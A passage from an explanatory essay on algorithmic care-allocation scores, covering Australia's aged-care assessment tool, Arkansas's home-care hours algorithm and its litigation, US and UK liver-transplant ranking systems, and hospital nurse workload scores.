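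Anderson was also dissatisfied with how the department had explained the algorithm. Without more openness, he wrote, the IAT was a "technological black box". The official who emailed colleagues in October 2025 had told them that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it, but the department had not given experts the equations they needed to do so. It published information about the classification algorithm only on 6 October 2026, and Anderson was not yet sure that outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. He found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One called for plain explanations, a means of review and public access to the rules and algorithms, and the other for a body to monitor automated decisions. He also found that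 the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This explains how opposition politicians could say that the algorithm had never been tried while the department cited 22,000 assessments.

By then the ministers had softened their position. In March Rae had said the tool was "doing a good job", but in their reply to Anderson, he and the health minister, Mark Butler, conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

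In November the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations. It called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override both algorithms at the point of assessment, HeadTopics reports. An override at that point would correct a wrong level before the applicant receives a letter or joins a queue, whereas escalation and review start only afterwards. The committee also considered a weeks-old mechanism for people with complex needs too inflexible at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

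Neither the committee nor the Ombudsman can force the government to act, and neither proposal includes funding. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help already approved for them. If assessors could raise levels freely and the budget stayed the same, that queue would grow. That risk is a reason to record every override, publish override rates by region and question the outliers, which the department could do with the monitoring it had already planned for the override button. Whether it also justifies forbidding overrides depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. The government has commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The exceptional-circumstances route should already be open by then.

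## Arkansas home care, where nurses lost control of care hours

Arkansas pays carers to visit elderly and disabled people whose needs are severe enough for a nursing home. The carers help them get out of bed, wash, eat and use the toilet. Until the end of 2015, a state nurse decided how many hours of help each person received. From January 2016, the nurse only asked the assessment questions, and an algorithm set the hours. Australia later divided the work the same way with its IAT. In Arkansas, however, people who lost hours sued, and their lawyers found out how the software worked and where it went wrong.

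### From a nurse's judgement to 23 groups

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who brought the lawsuits, describes how the nurse's job changed. Before 2013, a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) visited the applicant, asked about 30 questions and chose the hours. In 2013 DHS introduced ArPath, an electronic assessment with more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours. They worked under weekly caps, in practice 48 hours for people aged 65 and over and 56 for younger disabled people. In January 2016 DHS merged the programmes for these two groups into one, ARChoices. Nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm used the answers to place each person in one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), each with a fixed number of hours.

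A person's group is an acuity score, and for the nurse it was a fixed one. If x stands for the recorded answers, then

weekly hours = h(g(x))

where g turns the answers into a group and h turns the group into hours. The two steps had different authors. A Michigan university professor developed the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Past Contest Entries*, whereas DHS chose the hours for each group. DHS later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those hours. Someone could therefore be in exactly the right group and still get too little help, and nobody could check whether the group's hours had ever been enough.

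Only some of the answers affected a person's group. Legal Aid's guide gives a partial list of 27 factors that clients should make sure the nurse records. The list includes ventilators, pressure sores, dialysis, recent weight loss, diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis, and the help a person needs with moving in bed, using the toilet, getting on and off it, and eating. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in June 2018 that most people were limited to fewer than 40 hours of care a week. People who met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine, got more.

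An invented example shows how one answer could greatly change a patient's hours. ArPath generally rates activities from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), with 3 for "limited" and 4 for "extensive" assistance. Suppose the algorithm adds up the scores for the four activities and gives 32 hours a week for a total of 16 or more, and 24 hours for anything less. A woman who scores 4 on each activity gets 32 hours. If the nurse sees her on a good day and records a 3 for eating, her total is 15 and she loses eight hours a week. A nurse who chose the hours herself might have taken off one hour, or none. The real rules were more complicated, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, says small changes in the inputs reportedly made the results vary wildly.

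Groups like these can be useful for planning a budget because, across thousands of people, those who need more care than their group's average roughly balance those who need less. But a person who lives alone and needs more than the average goes without the extra care.

### Who lost hours

Bradley Ledgerwood, an alderman in the small town of Cash, has cerebral palsy. In early 2016 his care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, writes Hope K in *The People vs Artificial Intelligence*, a personal blog post. That 43% cut matches the average that he and the other plaintiffs alleged, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. Midpage's summary of the case reports that after such cuts the plaintiffs went without food, stayed in soiled clothing, missed treatments and faced a greater risk of falling.

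DHS told the court that it did not regularly count how many people lost hours, but in May 2016 it found that 47% of everyone on the programme, or about 4,000 people, had lost some. It gave no figures for the size of the cuts, or for how much anyone else gained. About 100 people went to Legal Aid within a year, and most of them had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. People with small cuts are less likely to call a lawyer, so this group isn't representative of all 4,000. But the new limits alone make it likely that the most disabled people lost the most, since few of those who had been getting 40 hours or more could keep them. The official maximum had risen to 81 hours, but nobody had qualified for it by September 2016.

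### The state's reasons

The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would start using "an objective tool" to allocate hours. By this account, the state removed the nurses' discretion because it made allocation less objective and because the federal government, which paid about 70% of the cost, wanted it removed.

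The first reason, consistency, is sensible in principle, and Australian officials later made the same argument. Legal Aid warns clients in its guide that nurses sometimes rush, record wrong answers or rate people as more capable than they are, even though its lawyers wanted nurses to have the final say. But in its account, DHS does not say how much nurses' decisions had varied, so the size of the problem the algorithm was meant to solve is unclear. As in Australia, the algorithm still relied on the assessor's answers.

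The software did not prove objective in practice either. It was supposed to give the same answer no matter who ran it, but during a federal trial in 2016, DHS's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client.

The second reason has better support. In June 2018 George Failla, a CMS official, wrote that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" and that Arkansas could not let nurses allocate the hours. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who ran the case, replied that Failla was answering a "very short and slanted" letter from the state. He pointed out that federal regulations did not require an algorithm, and that before 2016 Arkansas nurses had used an electronic assessment and still chosen the hours.

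The timing also weakens the state's case. DHS officials had testified about the federal requirement three weeks before that email. Mark White, a DHS deputy director, told the court he was not aware of any request from DHS to CMS to use a different method, or of any explicit wording that barred nurses from allocating hours, according to the chief justice's dissent in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2019). Other states seem to have kept their discretion. Vincent Mor, a health-policy professor at Brown University, said that some smaller states relied on personal assessments alone, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Failla's email is good evidence that Arkansas could not simply go back to its old method in the summer of 2018, but much weaker evidence that the state had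 no choice when it designed ARChoices.

Critics suspect that the real reason was money. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, describe such algorithms as a way for states to control spending without public comment. They found that five states' eligibility algorithms gave significantly different results for the same person, although all were supposed to measure the same federal requirement. They also obtained minutes from Nebraska in which consultants offered to adjust the algorithm so that fewer existing participants would qualify. This doesn't prove what Arkansas intended, and deep cuts were a risky way to save money. DHS estimated that a person on ARChoices cost $18,170 a year in total and a person in a nursing home $50,100. One extra nursing-home admission would cancel the savings from ending the programme's services for more than three average participants.

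### What the courts ruled on

The first case went to federal court, where Ledgerwood sued with Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. In July 2016, the judge in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* dismissed Ledgerwood's claims because Ledgerwood lacked standing at the time (Marshall, 2016). The judge ordered DHS not to reduce Jacobs's care before a final decision, but declined to stop the state from using ArPath.

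After a three-day trial that October, Marshall ruled for Jacobs on notice, finding that DHS had not properly explained the change to her. He rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards, meaning ones that people can find out and hold officials to. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016) announced that more than 7,000 people could "rest easier", but the judgment granted relief to Jacobs herself. She died the week after the ruling, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

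In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court, this time over the public notice an agency must give before it adopts a rule. They argued that the Arkansas Department of Human Services' announcement of the ARChoices rule had not disclosed that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. The short title on one form from the filing, the department's *Financial Impact Statement*, refers to "ARChoices-New-15" and does not mention RUGs. Craig Cloud completed the form and later testified, as director of the division that ran the programme, that he did not understand the algorithm.

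The circuit judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred DHS from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and cutting their hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld his order. It held that money could not repair the harm the plaintiffs had shown, that they were likely to win their claim about public notice, and that they did not have to use the department's own appeals process before suing. The court did not decide whether 32 hours was right for Ledgerwood or anyone else, and the order protected only the seven plaintiffs.

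In May 2018 Griffen barred DHS from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. Because DHS had lost over notice, it could give notice and keep the same algorithm. Instead, within days it got legislators to approve an emergency rule that contained the same method and needed no public comment. Griffen called this "a manufactured emergency", suspended the rule and held DHS in contempt.

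DHS said Griffen's orders left it with no lawful way to assess anyone, and 870 applications were waiting by June. Griffen blamed the department, which had offered no evidence that it couldn't return to nurse assessments in the meantime.

The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The majority reasoned that Griffen had banned the algorithm only until DHS "properly promulgated" a rule, and that an emergency rule with legislators' approval met that condition. By then, according to the opinion, DHS had adopted a new permanent rule and the circuit court had dissolved the injunction. The courts stopped DHS from using the algorithm for a time because of how the department had adopted it, so accounts in which a court threw the algorithm out, such as TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* (2025), go too far.

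### How the errors came to light

The lawsuits let De Liban's team question officials under oath and demand documents, which revealed much more than the rulings required. Cloud and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody at DHS who could. The Markup (2020) reports that the lawyers also discovered a mistake by the company that programmed the tool for the state, and that the software wrongly cut several people's hours. Hope K writes that the code left out cerebral palsy for nearly two years. Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy, though that alone doesn't show that the omission caused his cut.

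A nurse could not have found this error by assessing the patient carefully. She controlled the inputs, but the software failed to count cerebral palsy even when she recorded it correctly. Legal Aid says the nurses did not know how the algorithm worked, so even a nurse who was sure the hours were too low could not have said why. She could not change the hours, and her managers could not have explained them either.

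If the nurses had kept an override, they could have restored a patient's hours without knowing what was wrong with the code. If DHS had also recorded the overrides by diagnosis, a run of increases for people with cerebral palsy would have pointed to the missing condition, perhaps within months. But the nurses would have had to be willing to disagree with the algorithm, and DHS, which did not regularly count its own cuts, might not have read the records.

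People who lost hours could appeal, but doing so was risky. If they appealed within ten days, their care continued at the old level until the hearing, but if they lost, they owed DHS the cost of the continued care. Errors were also hard to prove to an official who could not follow the formula. An article reproduced by the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation describes reviewers who felt unable to question the tool's result. Osman and colleagues point out that winning an appeal restores one person's care but leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone else.

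Litigation is a slow and haphazard way to find a programming mistake. In Arkansas, it depended on a free legal service with the time to take depositions and on clients who could endure two years of hearings. Even then, the state could satisfy its courts by announcing the same formula properly. A case can get closer to the fault if the law allows a challenge to the tool itself. In Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities challenged the software that set their care budgets, relying on the tool's poor quality and on due process, the right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. Idaho agreed to improve the tool.

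In 2018, Missouri published a draft of its new eligibility algorithm before using it. Osman's organisation, Upturn, helped legal advocates and care providers test the draft, and they projected that it would cut off more than half of the people receiving care. The final version cut off far fewer people, though some long-standing recipients still lost their care.

### What replaced the groups

TechTonic Justice, which De Liban later founded, says the RUGs system ended in 2018 after the legislature told DHS to drop it. The timing is not entirely clear, because in April 2019 the Supreme Court described DHS's new permanent rule as still in effect but did not say whether the rule used RUGs.

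Nurses did not regain control of care hours. According to TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the next system was simpler but still used algorithms, and it classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. Three of them sued, and Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reports that the department settled and promised changes to prevent improper cuts.

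Nebraska has had a similar experience since 2025, when it began using an assessment from interRAI to place people with developmental disabilities in funding tiers. The AI Incident Database names interRAI, a research network, as the alleged developer of the Arkansas system. Nebraska says 717 more people have gained services since the change and that it has cut administrative costs, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. But nearly 600 people moved to lower funding levels. One of them, Doug Straub, is 45, cannot speak and needs someone to suction his breathing tube. He dropped one tier and lost about half the funding for his day programme, where he now shares an aide with two other people.

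His father was one of 238 people who had appealed by the end of January 2026. The department that made the cuts also decides the appeals, and it had not reversed any. The tool is unlikely to have made no mistakes in 238 disputed cases, so the appeals were probably not finding them. By September almost 900 people had had cuts, and Ohio and Indiana were introducing the same tool, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026).

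## Liver transplant rankings and the boards that grant exceptions

A government that admits it cut someone's home care too far can pay for more hours, but it can't buy another liver. Most donor livers go to a single patient, so a doctor who moves her own patient up the list pushes someone else down, often a stranger at another hospital. She isn't behaving badly, since patients expect their doctors to advocate for them, and the other patient's doctor is doing the same.

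This is the strongest case for a score that the treating doctor cannot alter. If a doctor exaggerates how sick one patient is, another patient loses out, so by Fama and Jensen's argument someone else should ratify the ranking. Officials in Arkansas and Australia could say the same about home care, but their case is weaker because a government that sets home-care scores saves money when the scores come out low. The liver rankings don't have this weakness, because the bodies that set them have about the same number of livers to give out whatever the order.

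### Intensive care as a way up the list

Until March 2002, American hospitals had considerable influence over where their patients ranked on the liver waiting list. Slides from PSC Partners, a charity for people with a bile duct disease, describe a list of 18,000 patients in a few broad categories, with fewer than 100 people in the top one and more than 10,000 in a single lower one. Waiting time therefore decided most cases, although it was a poor guide to how ill patients were. Hospitals could also increase it by listing patients years before they needed a liver.

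Admission to intensive care was a quicker way to move a patient up the list. Slides from Optum Health Education define one of the old categories, status 2A, as covering patients in intensive care with less than seven days to live. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, by the economist Jason Snyder (2010), reports that in practice a patient in intensive care went ahead of everyone outside it, however ill they actually were. *Liver allocation*, by the transplant physician James Trotter (2016), lists two bedside signs that hospitals also used for "gaming": fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure. Rating either sign is partly a matter of opinion. According to Snyder, people in the field widely believed that most hospitals gave almost everyone a high rating for the fluid, though no data exist to confirm it.

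The best-known case came from Chicago, where several transplant centres competed. Some of the University of Illinois's intensive-care patients allegedly spent weekends at home. One performed as a clown at a blood drive, and another was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard there was a liver for him. The authorities also alleged that one patient on the list was not eligible for a transplant. The university settled in 2003, and Jason Snyder puts the fine at $2 million. An economist who worked on kidney exchanges writes in the blog post *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market (by Jason Snyder)* (2009) that surgeons used to tell him incentives didn't matter in medicine because "no one chooses to become sick", and that the settlement made his job easier.

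Even decent doctors had a reason to move patients into intensive care to raise their place on the liver waiting list. Suppose two hospitals share a supply of livers, and each has one very ill patient and one who is less ill. If only one hospital moves its less ill patient into intensive care, that patient overtakes the other hospital's very ill one. The other hospital can protect its patients only by doing the same. Once both hospitals have moved everyone, the order is roughly what it was at the start, but some patients are occupying intensive-care beds they don't need.

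Snyder tested this by comparing the year before March 2002 with the year after, when a score based on blood tests, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), replaced being in intensive care as a basis for ranking patients. A higher MELD score means a greater risk of death. The data covered more than 10,000 transplants in 50 areas, 23 of which had only one transplant centre.

| | Year before | Year after |
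|---|---|---|
| Transplants from intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Transplants from intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD of intensive-care recipients, areas with one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD of intensive-care recipients, areas with several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Nationally, the share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, although the average recipient was slightly sicker in the second year. The share fell much more steeply where hospitals had competitors. In those areas, intensive care patients had been less ill than elsewhere, but this difference vanished once being in intensive care no longer gave patients priority. Snyder warns that this doesn't prove competition caused the gaming, since areas with many hospitals differ in other ways. But Scanlon and colleagues' earlier study of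 heart transplants, which Snyder cites, found a similar link between competition and top-priority listings, and that link disappeared after the criteria became less subjective in 1999.

Snyder also found little evidence that the gaming sent livers to healthier patients, which weakens the study as a case against doctors. If the gaming had done so, recipients in competitive areas should have become noticeably sicker once it stopped, but at the upper end of the estimate, each extra hospital in an area raised the average recipient's MELD by only 0.66 of a point. Snyder's explanation is that every hospital used intensive care to move its own sickest patients up the list, so the effects cancelled out.

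There is therefore strong evidence that doctors manipulate a ranking when they control its inputs, but only weak evidence that this deprived the sickest patients of livers. Even so, a patient might well have died because she was registered at the one scrupulous hospital in a competitive city, and regional averages would not show it. The wasted beds were also a real harm.

### The MELD score

Snyder describes blood tests as markedly harder to manipulate than the old criteria. A hospital still chooses when to draw the blood, but it can't easily invent the result. The 2002 version of MELD used three tests:

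- bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails to clear it
- INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots
- creatinine, a waste product that rises when the kidneys fail.

A 2016 update added sodium, which tends to fall in advanced liver disease. The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023 and added albumin, a protein the liver makes, and the patient's sex. *Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0 (MELD-3.0)*, a study of Korean patients with cirrhosis, gives the formula as

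MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56·ln(bilirubin) + 0.82·(137 − sodium) − 0.24·(137 − sodium)·ln(bilirubin) + 9.09·ln(INR) + 11.14·ln(creatinine) + 1.85·(3.5 − albumin) − 1.83·(3.5 − albumin)·ln(creatinine)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin, INR and creatinine values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 3 counts as 3. Because of the logarithms, proportions matter more than amounts. In someone with an albumin of 3.5, a creatinine that doubles from 1 to 2 adds 7.7 points, and so does one that doubles from 1.5 to 3. The two terms with minus signs stop the formula from counting the same decline twice, so that low sodium, for example, adds less when bilirubin is already high.

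The first of two invented patients is a woman with cirrhosis, whose results are bilirubin 4.0, INR 1.8, creatinine 1.4, sodium 131 and albumin 2.7. The second is a man with a tumour in a liver that otherwise works fairly well. His results are bilirubin 1.6, INR 1.2, creatinine 0.9, sodium 136 and albumin 3.3.

| Part of the formula | Woman with cirrhosis | Man with liver cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.00 | 6.00 |
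| Sex | 1.33 | 0 |
| Bilirubin | 6.32 | 2.14 |
| Sodium | 4.92 | 0.82 |
| Bilirubin and sodium together | −2.00 | −0.11 |
| INR | 5.34 | 1.66 |
| Creatinine | 3.75 | 0 |
| Albumin | 1.48 | 0.37 |
| Albumin and creatinine together | −0.49 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26.65, so 27** | **10.88, so 11** |

Scores run from 6 to 40. They rank patients by their risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant, according to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules. For an older version of the score, the PSC Partners slides give a three-month risk of death of 10% at a score of 22, 30% at 29, 50% at 33 and 80% at 38. The network offers a liver first to the most urgent patients at hospitals within a certain distance of the donor. A small group in immediate danger, status 1A, is listed separately from the scored patients. Among the rest, the woman at 27 comes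 far ahead of the man at 11, and neither patient's doctor has any say in that order.

Ray Kim, who worked on the later versions of MELD, told Medical Xpress (2022) that the 2002 change "really shuffled the waiting list", cut the risk of dying on it and increased transplants. He has an interest in the score's reputation, but Snyder's figures support his account. The share of livers going to patients with a MELD of 25 or more rose from 22% to 26% in a year. Recipients were already getting sicker before the reform, so MELD can't be credited with the whole rise.

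The score also treated women unfairly for two decades. According to UPMC (2025), a hospital group in Pittsburgh, women often have lower creatinine than men with equally severe disease, so the old formula gave them fewer points. The 1.33 points in the current version are meant to make up for this. Without them, the woman in the example would score 25 instead of 27. A doctor who noticed the problem in 2010 could not have fixed it by correcting the inputs, because her patient's creatinine result was accurate. But because every hospital used the same formula, researchers could find the pattern in national data, and one change could address it everywhere. The same bias would have been harder to prove and remove if it had come from thousands of separate judgements.

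### Asking for an exception

The man with a MELD score of 11 has a tumour that may grow until a transplant can no longer cure him. His score is low because MELD estimates the risk of dying from a failing liver in the next 90 days, and his liver isn't failing. OPTN (2017) allows a transplant programme to request an exception score when the calculated one does not reflect how severe the disease is.

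The hospital submits an exception request with the patient's diagnosis and clinical details. Reviews have become more automated over about the past ten years, according to UPMC (2026), and under the current policy patients with any of nine diagnoses qualify for automatic approval if they meet set criteria. The nine include liver cancer, cystic fibrosis, a clot in the artery that feeds the liver, and two lung conditions that liver disease can cause. All other requests go to the National Liver Review Board, which has separate boards for adults with liver cancer, other adults, and children. The reviewers are transplant professionals from around the country who use published guidance to decide whether to approve or refuse a request. An approved exception expires, so the hospital has to apply again if the patient is still waiting.

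The patient's own doctor requests the exception and contributes her knowledge of the case, but other specialists decide whether to grant it. Exceptions are a routine part of how the country allocates livers. In the two years from February 2020, the board reviewed 10,083 first requests and 12,686 requests for extensions, about 31 a day.

For years, the main criticism of exceptions was that they were too generous. Until May 2019, eleven regional boards reviewed the requests, and they applied different standards. Board members judged requests from nearby hospitals, whose staff would eventually judge theirs. Patients with exceptions also got transplants at a higher rate than patients without them, partly because of how their points accumulated. Under a design that an OPTN committee recommended for several diagnoses, a patient started at a score of 22 and received an increase every three months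 equivalent to another 10 percentage points of mortality risk. The score rose even if the patient's condition hadn't changed, while someone with cirrhosis but no exception had to get sicker to receive a higher score.

The national board was supposed to end the regional differences, and a separate change set how many points an exception is worth. OPTN's *Calculate Median MELD at Transplant around the Donor Hospital and Update Sorting* (2021), the proposal behind that change, sets exception scores relative to the median MELD of recent recipients at hospitals around the donor's. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, lists new medians roughly every six months in its *Current policy & guidance* index. Under the same proposal, if two patients have the same score and are equally compatible by blood type, the one whose score comes from blood tests rather than an exception goes first.

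Early results suggest that the reforms made exceptions slightly less generous. Noreen, Hirose and colleagues (2020), in *An Early Look at the National Liver Review Board*, found that the median score of exception patients at transplant fell from 29 to 28, while it stayed at 29 for everyone else. They also found a lower approval rate than under the regional boards, although the rate was rising again. UNOS, which ran the network, reported in *Two-year monitoring report summarizes National Liver Review Board activity* that after two years first requests were still approved less often than before, and extensions about as often. Automatic approvals had increased over the same period, which complicates the comparison. If software approves the obvious cases, reviewers are left with the doubtful ones and will refuse a larger share of them even if their standards haven't changed.

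When a diagnosis has clear criteria and a set number of points, automatic approval also makes the exception work like an extra line in the formula. The network has, in effect, learned where MELD falls short from individual cases argued before a board. Australia's planned review route for exceptional home-care cases could reveal similar gaps if officials record the exceptions it grants.

### Britain's Transplant Benefit Score

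MELD, the American score, does not account for how long a patient will live after the operation. Adler and Axelrod (2016) describe liver allocation as a conflict between urgency and utility, and MELD prioritises urgency. Since March 2018 the UK has tried to combine the two with its Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), which estimates how long a patient would survive with the particular liver on offer and subtracts how long the same patient would survive without a transplant. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, too many for anyone to work it out at the bedside, according to the inputs listed in *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme.

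The TBS ranks patients for livers from adult donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Super-urgent patients and a few other groups come first. Software then randomly sends 90% of the remaining livers to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer and 10% to patients with less common conditions. It ranks patients with less common conditions by waiting time. For the chronic liver disease and cancer group, it excludes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg and ranks the rest by TBS. The coordinating office offers the liver to the named patient at the top of the list, whose hospital has 45 minutes to reply.

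The surgeon may accept the liver for the named patient or decline it, but she cannot accept it for someone else on her own list. British surgeons use this veto often. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers March 2018 to September 2025. Excluding the first wave of Covid, the software offered 4,419 livers to the larger group, and 2,389 of them (54%) were transplanted into a named patient from that group. The median donor liver needed two named offers, and one patient received 34 offers. Livers that everyone declines go to a faster scheme, under which hospitals can take them for patients of their choosing. Hospitals transplanted 777 of the 2,006 livers that reached this stage.

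A refusal may just mean that the liver was poor or the wrong size, so these figures don't measure disagreement with the score. They show that the score determines whom the office asks first, and that the surgeon still has considerable power over what happens next. Surgeons had more power during that first Covid wave, from late March to early July 2020, when hospitals could consider a named offer for any of their patients.

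British doctors also kept the choice of recipient for one category of livers. When a donor is declared dead after the heart stops, the office offers the liver to a hospital, and the hospital picks the patient. These livers carry about twice the risk of failure, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the match to someone who knows the patient. They accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the review, or 26%. The share is probably growing. Transplants from these donors rose by 17.2% in 2024/25, while transplants after brain death fell by 4.4%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*.

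### Cancer patients and younger patients

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) made the first published complaint about the formula itself in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. They reported clinically implausible results for some patients with liver cancer and argued that an allocation formula must be open enough for doctors and patients to understand. The scheme's design could put these patients at a disadvantage, because it estimates survival with separate models for patients with and without cancer but ranks both groups together. If one model slightly overestimates survival without a transplant, everyone in that group moves down the list. A surgeon who notices the error can't correct it by declining offers, because her patient isn't receiving any.

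The second complaint came from younger patients, who in 2023 waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that the gap was about 40 days before the algorithm, with patients aged 26 to 39 waiting 172 days on average. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024) that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver through the scheme however ill they become.

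Much of this follows from the technical choice to count only five years of survival in the TBS. Suppose a woman of 30 can expect to live for 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a benefit of 1.2 years. A man of 65 can expect 1.5 years without and 4.2 with, a benefit of 2.7. He gets the liver, even though she might have lived another 40 years with it. Since 83% of British adults who have a planned first transplant are alive five years later, most recipients of any age do well by this measure, so the ranking depends heavily on who would die soonest without the operation, which tends to favour older patients.

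NHS Blood and Transplant replied to the BBC that someone has to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. Early data support the claim about saving lives. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation written partly by the body's own staff, found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not get worse. Researchers have also found that death rates evened out across age groups as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. Younger patients' longer wait was at least partly the result of a change that reduced deaths among older patients. People can reasonably object to that trade-off, but it is a choice about values, and letting each surgeon override the list for her own patient would not settle it.

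The benefit is less clear over a longer period. In the three years before the scheme, 10–11% of adults on the ordinary list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. In the years since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Covid explains some of the bad years, but the early success may not have lasted. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly.

NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the scheme several times. In September 2019 an untested change went in unnoticed with an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes and altered the number of named patients in the rankings. Staff removed it after eight days, much faster than in Arkansas, where a missing diagnosis reportedly went unnoticed for nearly two years. In October 2022 statisticians re-estimated the formula's weights. In May 2023, after discussion by its monitoring committee, the organisation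 set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer. Hospitals decide whom to admit, and American hospitals had exploited the same kind of input before 2002.

The organisation has also given priority to people with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden collapse in someone whose liver was already diseased. Many are in their thirties or forties, and 70% used to die within 28 days, according to the Royal Free Hospital in London. They now come ahead of everyone ranked by the TBS. Hospitals had registered 96 of them by September 2025. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still uses the TBS for the main list, so this change does not help a 30-year-old whose liver is failing slowly.

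## Hospital workload scores and nurse staffing

The scores hospitals use to measure nursing work affect how much care there is as well as who gets it, because hospitals can bring in more nurses, while doctors can't increase the supply of livers that a liver score allocates. The hospital also pays the nurses, so it saves money when the scores are low, like the state in Arkansas.

Many American hospitals now take these scores from the electronic health record, the software in which staff chart each patient's condition and treatment. Epic, one of the two companies that dominate the market, calls its version a workload score. It is an acuity score because it rates how much care a patient needs, but the patient with the highest score isn't always the sickest. A patient who is dying quietly may need fewer tasks than one recovering well from major surgery.

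### From the chart to the staffing number

Epic's software calculates a patient's workload score from what doctors have ordered and nurses have charted, so nurses do not have to fill in a form. It applies a long list of rules, and each rule that fits the patient adds points to the score. The rules cover assessments, medicines, wounds, drains, breathing tubes, help with daily activities, admissions and discharges. Some also take account of how often a task is due. Hospitals may customise the rules or use the ones Epic recommends. A nurse's workload is the sum of their patients' scores.

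The total has no unit and no maximum, so a score of 60 means little until the hospital decides how many points make an hour of nursing. Sentara Health, a hospital group in Virginia, built a tool that instead calculates care time directly from charting and doctors' orders, according to AMSN's *Medical-Surgical Nurses Play Important Role in New Patient Acuity Nursing Tool*. Oracle, Epic's main rival, sells Clairvia, which sorts charting, intravenous medicines and laboratory results into 16 domains. At Children's Minnesota, Clairvia then compares the patient with a healthy child who is not in hospital, according to *Clairvia* (2021), the hospital's explanation for charge nurses, who run a ward for a shift.

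A score without a unit is hard to use in an argument about staffing. In Kennedy and Cockerell's *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, an intensive-care nurse complains that a new system gave patients scores "on a scale of one to infinity", so nurses could no longer point to a number to show that a patient was too sick to share a nurse.

Managers use the scores alongside forecasts. In a video covered by Becker's Hospital Review's *How Epic predicts nurse staffing* (2024), an Epic executive said that workload scores and suggested assignments help balance the work within a unit. The executive also said that a forecast based on past occupancy and planned operations lets managers see whether the next few shifts have enough nurses.

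Accounts differ on how often the numbers change. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes the score as showing a patient's demands in real time. Hwang (2024), in *Risky Business*, published in the magazine of the union National Nurses United, writes that the system analyses the charting every four to five hours to predict staffing for the next shift. Both can be true if the score changes with each entry and the staffing prediction runs at intervals, though either way the software can count only what somebody has entered.

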